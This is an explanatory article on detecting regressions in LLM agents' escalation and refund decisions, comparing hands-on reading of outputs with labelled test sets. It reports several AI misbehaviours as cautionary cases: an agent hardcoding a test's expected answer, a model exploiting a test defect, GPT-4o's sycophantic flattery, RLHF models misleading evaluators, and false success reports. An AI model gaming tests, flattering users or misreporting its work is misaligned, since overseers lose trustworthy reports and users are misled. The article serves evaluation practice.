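# Measuring regressions in the decisions of LLM agents with labelled test sets

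## Agents, binary decisions and regressions

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) together with the software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. The model itself only takes in and produces text. The software, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, gives the model a request and a list of tools, runs the tool calls that the model writes, and feeds the results back until the task ends. Agents answer customers, write code and operate other software, and in doing so they make decisions that staff would otherwise make.

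A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a function and gives its inputs. For example, a customer tells a fictional online shop's refund agent that a kettle arrived broken. The model writes a call to the order-lookup function with the order number, and the harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes a call to the refund function for $30, and the harness runs it, which issues the refund. Finally, the model writes a polite message to the customer.

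A run's trace is the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. Its outcome is the state of the system after the run, regardless of what the agent reported. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The trace may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. A false success is an error in which the agent reports success but the state of the system contradicts it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies this error.

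### Two ways to be wrong

Much of what an agent writes has no single correct version. Two replies to the owner of the broken kettle can both be fine without sharing a sentence. A binary decision is a choice between two options that lead to different actions, such as paying or refusing, deleting a file or keeping it, and escalating a case to a human or settling it alone. Someone can write down the correct option for each test case in advance, and this is the case's label. A labelled set is a fixed collection of test cases with their labels.

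The actions can be expensive. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents six small simulated incidents built for testing agent software. In one, the agent issues a refund for an amount taken from the order number. In another, the agent is asked to trade about $1,000 of stock and sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. ICAEW, the accountancy institute, describes a real case in which an agent at PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, deleted a company database in nine seconds.

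Text alone can also cost a company money. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a discount afterwards. No such policy existed, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. The chatbot's answer did harm only because the customer believed it and acted on it, whereas a wrong tool call takes effect without anyone having to read it.

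Set against its label, a decision on escalation lands in one of four cells:

| | Label: escalate | Label: do not escalate |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent escalates** | Correct escalation | Needless escalation (wastes staff time) |
| **Agent does not escalate** | Missed escalation (the agent acts where a human should have decided) | Correctly settled alone |

Statisticians would call two of these cells false positives and false negatives, but the plain names are safer because which cell is which depends on the option counted as "positive". *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, counts trusting the model as the positive, so a false positive there is an error that escapes human review. Someone who counts escalation as the positive would call the same error a false negative.

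The two errors rarely cost the same. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, model the choice with two prices: a labour cost whenever the agent escalates, and a larger error cost whenever it acts and turns out to be wrong. Suppose the agent has probability *p* of being right. Acting then costs (1 − *p*) times the error cost on average, while escalating costs the labour for certain. Escalation is the cheaper option whenever

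*p* < 1 − (labour cost ÷ error cost).

If making an error is four times as bad as asking for a review, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. If an error is twenty times as bad, the threshold rises to 95%. An agent can therefore make the wrong decision about escalation either by misjudging how likely it is to be right or by applying the wrong threshold.

In California, a missed escalation may soon also violate state law. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that the law, AB 1609, takes effect on 1 January 2027 for businesses with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, when a customer asks for a human agent during business hours, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment within one business day. The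 duty applies only when the customer asks, so it covers only some of the cases that ought to reach a person.

### Regression, negative flip, silent failure

A regression is a behaviour that became worse after a change to the model, the prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives), the tools or the surrounding software. The term comes from software engineering. A new version can have regressions without being worse overall.

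*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020), a paper on image classifiers, introduced the term "negative flip" for a single regression, which is a test image that the old model labelled correctly and the new model labels wrongly. A positive flip is the reverse, an old mistake that the new model corrects. Two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting point both scored 78.3% on a standard image test but disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If those disagreements split evenly between negative and positive flips, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on about one image in twenty without changing the score.

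Sheng and Lu (2026) apply the idea to language models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. One of their examples is a quiz question about the loudest animal on Earth. Qwen2.5, an openly available model, gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but its successor Qwen3 answered the howler monkey. The negative flip rate is the percentage of such cases.

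A single flip in an agent's decision is weak evidence of a regression, because some flips happen by chance. Chawla and Koul point out that a rerun of an agent rarely repeats the same path even when nobody has changed the code, since the model's computation varies slightly between runs and the tools read data that has since changed. A regression is a worsening beyond what chance would explain.

Some regressions are easy to notice. If a new version writes refund calls in a format that the harness rejects, many error messages appear within minutes. A silent failure is a wrong result that raises no error and looks normal to whoever reads it. Wrong binary decisions are nearly always silent failures because both options are valid outputs. For example, "do not escalate" is a well-formed answer even when the request should have gone to a human.

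Researchers use the term in somewhat different senses. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies it to agents' work that passes its tests but is insecure, and counts 170 confirmed instances in 1,030 traces. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, uses it for a failure whose error signal exists somewhere in the system but never reaches a human in a form they can act on. Wu's examples come from a personal-assistant agent that he built and runs. In one, a logging bug saved a web error page in place of the agent's source material, and the language model turned the error text into a confident industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", referring to a site for sharing AI models. The user received it as a routine digest, and every automated test still passed. Conventional software that receives an error page will often crash or print it, whereas a language model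 can produce plausible text despite the error.

### What can cause a regression

Five kinds of change matter in practice: a new model, an edited prompt, a changed tool, a change in the surrounding software, and an unannounced update by the model's provider.

A new model is an obvious possible cause of regressions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines what happens when a team replaces a model with its successor by changing only the model's name in the code. The models grade how relevant a text is to a search. Newer versions shifted the boundaries between grades and got some cases wrong that their predecessors had got right. These regressions became less frequent in later releases of one family, and between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash the rate was 2.3% under one of the two prompts tested. The other prompt produced much higher rates for nearly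 all model families, so the regression rate depends partly on the prompt, even when the prompt stays the same between versions. If the 2.3% rate carried over to a refund agent, about 23 in every thousand decisions would be newly wrong.

Changing the model seems especially likely to affect when an agent escalates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models cases such as loan applications and told them how accurate a simple statistical rule is on such cases. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a human. The researchers estimated the stated accuracy at which each model escalates half the time. It was 91% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and 53% for the larger GPT-5-mini, but in the Qwen3.5 family it was 56% for the small model and 81% for the large one. A team that replaced one of these models with the other from the same family, and kept the prompt, would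 get a different escalation policy without having chosen it. It is fairly reasonable to infer that an ordinary upgrade could have the same effect, but the study compares models of different sizes, not successive releases.

Prompt edits do similar damage on a smaller scale. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracks individual test cases across successive revisions of a prompt and records which cases each revision fixes or breaks. When a revision fixes about as many cases as it breaks, the overall score barely changes, so the study also measures churn, the amount of behaviour that changed in either direction.

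A tool can start to fail even when the agent that uses it has not changed. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes responses from an API (the interface through which one program requests data from another) that have the right format and a success code but contain a wrong value. For example, if the shop's order lookup started returning the dispatch date in the field that used to hold the delivery date, the refund agent would correctly apply its 30-day rule, but to the wrong date.

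Anthropic counts the software around the model, called the harness, as part of the agent, so a test of an agent tests the model and harness together. In one of Wu's incidents, a component looked for a configuration file in three places, but the deployment process had put it in a fourth. The component switched to an unfiltered mode and ran that way for five days. The tests kept passing because their own files were where the programmer had wrongly assumed the real ones would be. This is one person's account of one system, so it shows that such failures happen but gives little evidence of how often.

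*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* cites earlier work by Ma and colleagues (2024) on behaviour that was correct until an API update broke it. Regressions are harder to catch when a provider changes the model without notice than when a team edits its own prompt, because the team does not know when to test.

### A refund agent that gets worse

Back to the fictional shop. Its agent handles 1,000 requests a day. In 40 of them the shop's policy calls for a human, for instance because the claim looks fraudulent or the sum is large, and the agent should settle the other 960 alone. The shop replaces the old version of the agent with a new one. Suppose that both versions face the same day's requests:

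| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct escalations (of 40) | 36 | 28 |
| Missed escalations (of 40) | 4 | 12 |
| Needless escalations (of 960) | 19 | 19 |
| Correctly settled alone (of 960) | 941 | 941 |
| Overall accuracy | 97.7% | 96.9% |

Missed escalations triple, and accuracy falls by less than one percentage point. The arithmetic behind this is simple. Overall accuracy is an average of the agent's accuracy on the two groups of requests, weighted by their size:

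accuracy = 0.04 × (share of the 40 escalated) + 0.96 × (share of the 960 settled alone).

The first share drops from 90% to 70%, but its weight is only 0.04, so the average falls by 0.8 percentage points. An agent that never escalated anything would still score 96.0%. Accuracy can even rise when the dangerous error becomes more frequent. If the new version had also cut its needless escalations from 19 to 10, it would have scored 97.8%, slightly better than the old one, while still missing 12 cases.

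The shop can learn more by comparing costs. If each escalation takes $5 of staff time and each missed escalation loses $100 on average, the old version costs $675 a day, with 55 escalations and 4 misses, and the new version costs $1,435 a day, with 47 escalations and 12 misses. Anyone who watches only the support team's workload would think the new version is cheaper, because it makes fewer escalations.

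The daily totals also don't show how many decisions went from right to wrong. Among the requests that needed a human, there are 8 negative flips if the 12 missed cases include the old 4, and 12 if they include none of them. The 19 needless escalations add no flips if they are the same requests as before, and 19 if they are all different. The total is therefore between 8 and 31, and finding the exact number requires comparing the two versions case by case. On a live day, the 12 customers whose cases should have reached a human get replies as courteous and fluent as everyone else's, and the shop doesn't even have this table, because nobody has labelled the 1,000 requests.

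People who build agents disagree about how to notice such a change. Some prefer to read the agent's outputs and use the product themselves, because an attentive person can catch faults that nobody thought to test for. Others prefer to run both versions on a labelled set and count the wrong decisions of each kind, though someone has to write and defend the labels. Still others prefer to give the traces to a model judge, a language model that grades the agent's work, because it can grade far more traces than a team of readers could.

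## The case for reading outputs and using the product

Developers call it a vibe check when they try a model for a while and judge how it behaves. Olshansky, a developer who has worked on machine learning at Twitter, Magic Leap and Waymo, wrote during the GPT-4 era that vibe checks make up 99% of the evaluation LLM developers do in practice. The figure is a guess, but he seriously defends the practice, calling it "the good enough solution" for daily work and saying that developers rely on it more than they like to admit. When Llama 3 came out, he looked at the benchmark table, then ran the model with his own prompt and decided he still preferred GPT-4. He concedes that regression testing at scale needs metrics.

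### What reading can find

The best argument for reading outputs is that a test checks only what its author thought of. O'Reilly's *Evals Are NOT All You Need* compares a hotel website, where users pick dates and cities from menus, with a chat window, where they can type anything. A support team may have written 200 test conversations about returns and delivery times, but none about a customer who asks whether she can return something after her dog chewed the box, or one whose parcel never arrived and who is moving house next week. A new version of an agent can also fail in a way the old one never did, and the team is unlikely to have a test for that.

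Hamel Husain gives this advice in *AI Evals*, a set of answers from a course he teaches with Shreya Shankar: "Write evaluators for errors you discover, not errors you imagine." He adds that people change their minds about what a good output is as they read, which he calls criteria drift. In his example, a support agent passes refunds to a human exactly as the policy requires, and the team realises how frustrating customers find this only after reading several conversations. A labelled set built from the policy would count those escalations as correct.

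Reading is also quick. Husain advises a team to spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs whenever it makes a significant change, and to have one person who understands the users decide what counts as good. Vivek Haldar, in *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks*, also thinks a team can learn a lot from tens of examples. "Embrace the vibe-checks, but be structured about it," he writes, meaning that the team should keep a small set of representative inputs and write down the properties a good output should have. For a model judge, by comparison, Husain suggests 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure.

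How many outputs someone needs to read depends on how large an effect a change has. Anthropic observes that early in an agent's development each change often has a clear effect, so a small sample is enough to show it. Anthropic gives this as a reason to start with a small test set, but it applies equally to reading outputs. Suppose an edit to the prompt makes the refund agent ask for the order number twice in 40% of conversations, which it never did before. Someone who reads 20 conversations will find about eight cases on average, and the chance of finding none is roughly 1 in 27,000.

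Anthropic says that teams get "surprisingly far" with manual testing, in-house use and intuition, but that these methods stop working once the agent is in production and growing. Users start to report that the agent feels worse, and the team can only guess whether it is.

Teams that have test scores still need to read transcripts. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a blog post from Arize, which sells evaluation tools, describes an Anthropic engineer, Buleandra, whose test showed a large gain for a newer model. He read the transcripts before sending the result to the research team, and found that the newer model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test's software. Once he fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared. Anthropic's rule is that nobody should take a score at face value until someone has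 read some of the transcripts.

### Developers who ship on hands-on use

Early versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found relevant code by searching an index prepared in advance. The team later let the model run ordinary text searches instead, for as many rounds as it needed. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast interview, lead engineer Boris Cherny says that the new method outperformed everything else by a lot. When the host asked on what benchmark, he mentioned some internal ones but said the judgement was "mostly vibes. It just felt better." He also preferred the new method because an index goes out of date and someone has to store it securely.

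His colleague Cat Wu says in the same interview that most of Anthropic's researchers use Claude Code every day, so they see the model's failures themselves and can target them in training. In one failure Cherny describes, he asks the agent to make a test pass, and five minutes later it passes because the agent has written the expected answer directly into the code. An automated check would count that as a success, but the person who asked for the work can see that it is useless. In Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It*, Wu also describes deciding which prototypes staff should try and setting a quality threshold for this in-house use.

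The team behind Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, seems to go further. According to the notes to Latent Space's *Amp*, Quinn Slack and Thorsten Ball ship 15 times a day with no code reviews. Web Directions' *Amp*, a summary of the conversation, reports that Ball puts continuous shipping and immediate in-house use ahead of formal evaluation metrics because models and agents change so fast. Presumably, a test suite would soon be out of date, whereas colleagues using the current version would report problems quickly.

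Claude Code is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. Lenny's Newsletter's *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, the notes to an interview with Husain and Shankar, calls the popular claim that Claude Code has "no evals" misleading. Anthropic's own account is that the product began with fast changes based on feedback from staff and outside users. The team added tests later, at first for narrow matters such as concise answers and file edits, and then for harder ones such as over-engineered code. (Claude Code still had regressions in 2026, which a later section covers.)

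Coding agents are also an unusually easy case for this approach. The blogger Steve (2026) points out in *Eval Theatre* that the people who build them also use them and can easily check whether the code works. Few other products have that advantage, and he remarks that doctors will not be trying out a clinical tool between patients. The engineers at the fictional shop don't send their own agent real claims for broken kettles, whether honest or fraudulent. They could make some up, but then they would be testing requests they imagine, which is the weakness they see in labelled sets.

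A team in that position can rely on its customers instead. Zapier, an automation company, lets people without technical training build their own agents. *Turning Fails into Features*, a summary of a talk by two Zapier engineers (Wilinski and Balocco, 2025), says that narrow tests can mislead a team about which model to choose and that real users must make the final decision. But customers can only judge errors they notice. The shop's customers have no reason to complain about a refund that a human should have stopped.

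### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of hands-on testers noticing something that the metrics did not show involved a chat model, not an agent. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI published its own account a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

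The update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI trains such an update partly by scoring the model's responses with several reward signals and adjusting the model towards responses that score well. This time it added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

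OpenAI put the new model through four kinds of check before release:

- Offline evaluations, which are tests on stored datasets, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. They generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and with answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health.
- A/B tests gave the new version to a small number of users and compared ratings and usage. These users seemed to like it.
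- Internal experts spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI itself calls vibe checks. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The expert testers did not identify the fault as sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody had included it in what testers were asked to look for, and some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few subjective remarks, and it chose to launch.

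The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI now says that launching was the wrong call and that the testers' impressions "were hinting at something important".

On one reading of these events, the testers were right and the company overruled them. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake in the affair. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Nathan Lambert (2025) thinks this mistake comes naturally to researchers and engineers, who trust measurements over gut feelings, and that having hundreds of measurements makes it easy to believe nothing is missing. He cites Jeff Bezos's remark that when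 the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, generally because the company is measuring the wrong thing.

The other reading is that an impression too vague to identify a failure could not reasonably outweigh the numbers, and that a labelled test would have. Nobody can tell from "slightly off" what to fix or how serious the problem is. A set of conversations in which a user proposes something rash, each labelled with whether the model should endorse the plan, would have produced a figure to compare with the previous version's. Lambert's account supports this reading too, because he says OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it extended its evaluations. Two months later, Willison (2025) also supported it, writing in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* that robust testing is the most important difference between reliable AI systems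 and ones built on hope.

Whether testers should be able to stop a launch depends partly on how often they say that a model feels off when nothing is wrong. If they complain about half of all updates, giving them that power would block many good ones. OpenAI's account doesn't give the rate of false alarms, and it can't be estimated from one bad launch. Lambert says that weird models are common and that testers can talk themselves into either verdict. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica accepts that experts may pick up subtle shifts better than benchmarks do, but doubts that their judgements are stable or reveal much about the actual risk of an update. She also notes that all this is much easier to see in hindsight.

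The second reading also has a gap, because someone would have had to write the test. OpenAI could have foreseen sycophancy, since its published principles for model behaviour already discouraged it. But its offline evaluations covered personality and still looked good, so a test would have helped only if it had targeted the right behaviour. OpenAI's remedies fit both readings. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, and it began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

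OpenAI describes a choice between shipping and withholding, but it could also have asked the testers to reread the conversations that had felt off and write down what was wrong with each. Twenty notes that a reply had praised a bad plan would have been much harder to overrule than a feeling. The case is more encouraging for reading chat than for reading agents' decisions, because sycophancy is visible in the text, whereas an agent can fail to escalate and still write a good reply.

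### Error analysis

Husain and Shankar teach a disciplined form of reading that they call error analysis. It borrows its method from qualitative social research and goes roughly like this:

1. Collect a varied sample of traces. About 100 is a reasonable pool.
2. Have someone who knows the field read them and write a free-form note on anything that looks wrong, concentrating on the first fault in each trace.
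3. Group similar notes into types of failure.
4. Count the traces in each group.
5. Continue until new traces stop revealing new types or changing the old ones.

The reader concentrates on the first fault because early errors cause later ones. Husain also advises waiting to ask why a fault occurred until the team has decided which problems to fix, since asking earlier slows the reader down. A language model can help group the faults and search for more examples of a fault that the reader has described. But he wants a person to annotate at least 30 traces first, because a model's early guesses can bias the reader's judgement.

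Suppose the shop has just switched to the new version of its refund agent, and an experienced member of the support team reads 50 random traces. In one of them the customer has two recent orders. The agent looks up the older one, concludes that the 30-day limit has passed, refuses the refund and apologises for a delay that never happened. The reader could list several faults but writes only "looked up the wrong order". She finds no fault in 36 of the traces. Her notes on the other 14 fall into four groups:

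| Type of failure | Traces (of 50) | What the team does next |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the wrong order when the customer has several | 6 | Writes a code check on the order number |
| Asks for details that the customer has already given | 4 | Edits the prompt |
| Promises a payment date that the policy doesn't support | 3 | Edits the prompt |
| Settles a claim that needed a human | 1 | Looks for more cases |

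If the shop's engineers had written their tests first, they might well have given every imaginary customer a single order and missed the most common failure in the table. The right-hand column follows Husain's advice on cost, which is to first fix whatever a clearer prompt will fix, use cheap code checks where a rule can identify the failure, and save expensive graders for problems that persist.

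The last row shows that 50 traces reveal little about how often a rare error occurs. In the first section's example, the old version missed 4 escalations in 1,000 requests and the new version missed 12. A random sample of 50 would contain at least one miss about 18% of the time with the old version and about 45% of the time with the new one. A reader who finds one learns that the agent sometimes fails to escalate, which is worth knowing, but she can't tell from one case that the error has become three times as frequent.

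Husain recommends targeted sampling for rare failures. The team searches for signals that tend to accompany the failure, which for the shop might be large sums or repeated claims from one customer, and reads those traces. This gives the team more examples and a sharper definition of the failure, but it can't show how often the failure occurs, because the team picked the traces for being suspicious. Husain also keeps some random traces in every batch so that the team can still find failures that the signals miss.

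Counting only first faults can hide errors in the decision a team is watching. If the agent looks up the wrong order and later fails to escalate, the second error isn't counted, and a team could fix the first and be surprised by the second. Husain allows readers to tag every independent failure when they have time. A missed escalation is serious enough that the shop should probably do so.

Error analysis is the first of three stages in Husain's guide, and neither he nor Shankar offers it as a replacement for labelled tests. In the second stage, the team builds a check for each important type of failure. In the third, it assembles a repeatable set of examples, including every failure it has confirmed, and runs the set whenever the application changes. These sets often grow to 100 examples or more. Husain repeats the error analysis after a significant change such as a new model or prompt, typically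 with at least 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks, and looks at 10 to 20 traces a week in between. He reports that error analysis and evaluation together took 60–80% of development time on the projects he and Shankar have worked on.

Anthropic recommends writing tests for a planned ability before the agent has it, partly because this makes a team decide what success means. Husain's answer to that practice is "Generally no", because he says nobody can anticipate what will break. He makes an exception for rules where success is clear in advance, such as never mentioning a competitor. Haldar makes a similar exception. He defends vibe checks for outputs such as summaries, where success is partly a matter of taste, but not for fraud detection, where anyone can measure the error rates.

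Many binary decisions fall under both exceptions. If the shop's policy sends every claim above $200 to a human, someone can write those test cases and their labels before reading any traces. But they would have to read traces to discover a customer who splits a $600 claim into four to stay under the limit.

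## What a human reader overlooks in a decision

A reader can read the complete trace and still mistake a wrong decision for a right one. It is easy to see that the refund agent asked for the order number twice. It is harder to tell whether a claim should have gone to a human, because that depends on the shop's policy, on facts the agent may never have looked up, and sometimes on how the agent treats hundreds of similar claims. Readers overlook roughly five kinds of error: an action the agent didn't take, a wrong decision with a persuasive reason, an internal error that the model has turned into plausible text, a shifted threshold, and a decision that varies between runs.

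### An action the agent did not take

A customer of the fictional shop asks for a $180 refund on a coffee machine. It is her fourth claim this month, and the policy sends repeated claims to a human. The agent looks up the order, confirms that the machine arrived nine days ago, pays the refund and writes a friendly message. Every line of the trace is accurate, but the agent should have escalated the claim. It never looked up the claim history, so nothing in the trace shows that escalation was required. The reader can notice the error only by working out what a good trace would have contained.

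In an extreme case from Wu's records of his personal-assistant agent, a new daily analysis was tested and deployed but never ran, because nobody had added the line that schedules it. Since it never ran, there was no log for anyone to read. The longest silent failure in his records lasted 60 days and involved a backup that the operating system was blocking. The operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the diagnosis software recorded as normal.

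People do notice some absences. One of the remarks that exposed a failure in Wu's system came from someone who was expecting the previous day's analysis and said it hadn't arrived. But nobody at the shop is waiting for one particular claim out of a thousand to reach the support team.

### A wrong decision with a persuasive reason

The shop's policy also requires the agent to send every claim above $200 to a human. A customer claims $240 for a damaged lamp, and the agent offers $190, which she accepts. The agent then notes that the agreed amount is below the limit and settles the claim itself. But the policy's limit applies to the amount claimed, not the amount paid. A human reader will probably agree with the agent's reasoning unless they open the policy.

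In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accept wrong answers from a model that argues for those answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The researchers compared two small models, long since superseded, before and after this training. In a reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, and could see the model's choice and argument as they decided. In a programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run their own tests.

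The researchers then looked at the questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after. In a second version, the share rose from 47% to 70%, and in the programming task, from 30% to 48%. Training hardly improved the models' accuracy.

Later work casts doubt on the claim that ordinary RLHF causes this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported serious faults in the training. The software had cut the passages so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The system that scored the model's arguments was not given the passage, so the model could improve its score only by sounding right. When they fixed these faults in one of the three set-ups and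 used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, but they did not repeat the tests on people.

Those tests still seem relevant to reading. The faults explain how the models became persuasive, but people still believed the result. A hurried reader probably accepts many wrong answers when the argument is good, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The tests used passages and code, not agents' decisions, and a support team member who knows the policy well would presumably do better.

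The reader is also at a disadvantage because she sees the agent's decision in the trace before she has formed her own view. Automation bias is psychologists' term for people's tendency to give a machine's recommendation too much weight.

### An internal error turned into plausible text

A shop's fraud-check service is down, and the agent's call to it returns an error page. The agent writes that there are no concerns about the account and pays the refund. A reviewer who reads only the conversation with the customer sees a normal refund. The error is visible in the tool result, but to find it the reviewer has to scroll past a lot of machine output that is nearly always fine.

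Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible" and counts it in 4 of the 22 incidents he documented over eight weeks in 2026. The fabricated "platform crisis" was one of them. In another, the system had saved an automatic alert in the chat history as if it were an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question thirty-six minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task and told him to change a security setting on his computer. In a third, a model given a list of research papers for a digest inferred that the user's project had shipped and announced a public release that never happened.

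In the remaining incident, a weekly review failed to reach its language model, so a simple script filled the page with leftover headings. The status file recorded that the model had run, and the page looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

Even so, Wu's records are the best evidence for having a person read the output. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, and nearly all of them kept passing during these incidents. Wu attributes roughly 70% of the discoveries to a person looking at the output as an ordinary user would. He then set aside 30 minutes a week for this, with no coding allowed, and these sessions continued to find more than the automated checks did.

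The 70% is not a reliable estimate. It comes from one system with an unusually attentive operator. The records include only incidents that the tests missed and somebody eventually found, so the figure excludes any failure that readers and tests both missed. Wu and his AI collaborator, Claude, classified the incidents without an independent check, and Claude drafted the paper. The incidents also took between 13 hours and 60 days to discover. The new version of the refund agent misses 8 more escalations a day than the old one, so a 60-day delay would let through 480 extra cases.

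In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran controlled tests on systems in which several LLM agents divide up a task, and found that about 75% of the failures raised no error. An error monitor would miss these failures, but a reader may not, since the researchers say they became apparent when someone inspected the output. Missing or underspecified answers made up 48% of all failures, and a reader can usually recognise an answer that lacks something. Wrong facts made up another 28%, and a reader has to know the right answer to catch those.

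A wrong binary decision is more like a wrong fact than a missing answer. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the tests used small models from 2025 and earlier, and a model judge assigned the types of failure, often in disagreement with other judges.

An agent can also claim to have done something it hasn't, or reach the right outcome by taking a forbidden step. Later sections cover those errors.

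### A shifted threshold

A reader who judges one trace at a time can miss a drop in how often an agent escalates. Suppose a shop's policy tells its agent to escalate any claim that looks suspicious. The old version escalated a customer's third claim in three months, and the new version tends to wait for the fifth. A reader opens a trace in which the new version settled a fourth claim. She thinks the decision was reasonable because the customer sent photographs and the sums were small, and she may well be right about that customer. She would probably say the same about most of the others. But the agent now escalates 70% of the requests that the shop wants a human to see, down from 90%.

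This change shows up only in the escalation rate, and even there it is hard to detect from live traffic. In the shop's example, escalations fall from 55 to 47 a day. A daily count of about 55 typically varies by about seven either way by chance, and a sale or a faulty batch of kettles could move it much further. To be confident that the threshold has moved, the shop would have to average over many days or give both versions the same requests.

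The reader's threshold for flagging a decision can also move. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people sort items into categories one at a time. When one category becomes rarer and nobody tells them whether their answers are correct, they start to put more borderline items into it. Similarly, if a new version of an agent made fewer obvious mistakes, someone reading its traces might start to flag decisions she used to accept, and report that the agent had not improved.

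### A decision that varies between runs

An agent can make different decisions when it runs again on the same request. Suppose the old version would escalate a certain claim in nine runs out of ten, and the new version in seven. If the same rates held for all 40 of the day's difficult requests, the old version would escalate 36 on average and the new one 28, as in the shop's example. This drop would occur without any single request going from reliably right to reliably wrong.

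A reader who compares one run of each version will usually learn nothing about the change. The possibilities for a single request are:

| What the reader sees | Chance |
|---|---|
| Both versions escalate | 63% |
| Only the old version escalates | 27% |
| Only the new version escalates | 7% |
| Neither escalates | 3% |

In nearly two-thirds of cases she sees two correct decisions, and in 7% she sees what looks like an improvement.

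Ma and colleagues ran each of 12 example systems at least 20 times to measure how much agents vary between runs. They compared which components called each other, and in what order, on scales from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Runs of the same system averaged 0.86 for shared calls and 0.65 for order. One trace therefore doesn't reliably predict the next, but these scores don't measure how often the final decision changes, because an agent can often reach the same decision by a different path.

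### How many traces someone has to read

Even a reader who recognised every missed escalation would first have to come across one. With the new version, 98.8% of requests contain no miss, so the chance that 50 random traces contain none is 0.988 to the power of 50, or about 55%. The same calculation for other numbers gives:

| Random traces read | Chance of meeting no missed escalation, old version | Chance, new version |
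|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82% | 55% |
| 100 | 67% | 30% |
| 250 | 37% | 5% |
| 500 | 13% | 0.2% |

A reader therefore needs to read about 250 traces to be 95% sure of seeing at least one miss by the new version. At the pace Husain suggests (20 to 50 outputs in half an hour), this would take between two and a half and six hours. That is practical for an important release, but few teams would do it for every prompt edit.

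She would have to read even more traces to tell the two versions apart. In 250 traces, she would find on average one miss by the old version and three by the new one. But about a fifth of the time, she would find at most one miss by the new version and have no reason to think anything had changed.

### Reading only the escalated cases

The support team reads every case that the agent escalates, but it cannot find missed escalations this way, because the agent handles those cases itself. With the old version, the team saw 55 escalations a day and judged 36 of them necessary. With the new version, it sees 47 and judges 28 necessary. The share of necessary escalations has fallen only slightly, from 65% to 60%, but this share does not account for cases that the agent should have escalated and didn't.

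Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes it as evaluating a decision system with data that the same system helped to collect. In bail decisions, for example, nobody learns whether a defendant kept in custody would have offended if released, so the court has outcomes only for the people it released. In the shop, the agent chooses which of its own decisions a human will check.

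Medicine has a version of the same problem, known as verification bias. Doctors often send patients for a biopsy only after a positive scan. If they check few of the patients with negative scans, they find few of the cancers that the scan missed, so the scan appears to miss fewer cancers than it does.

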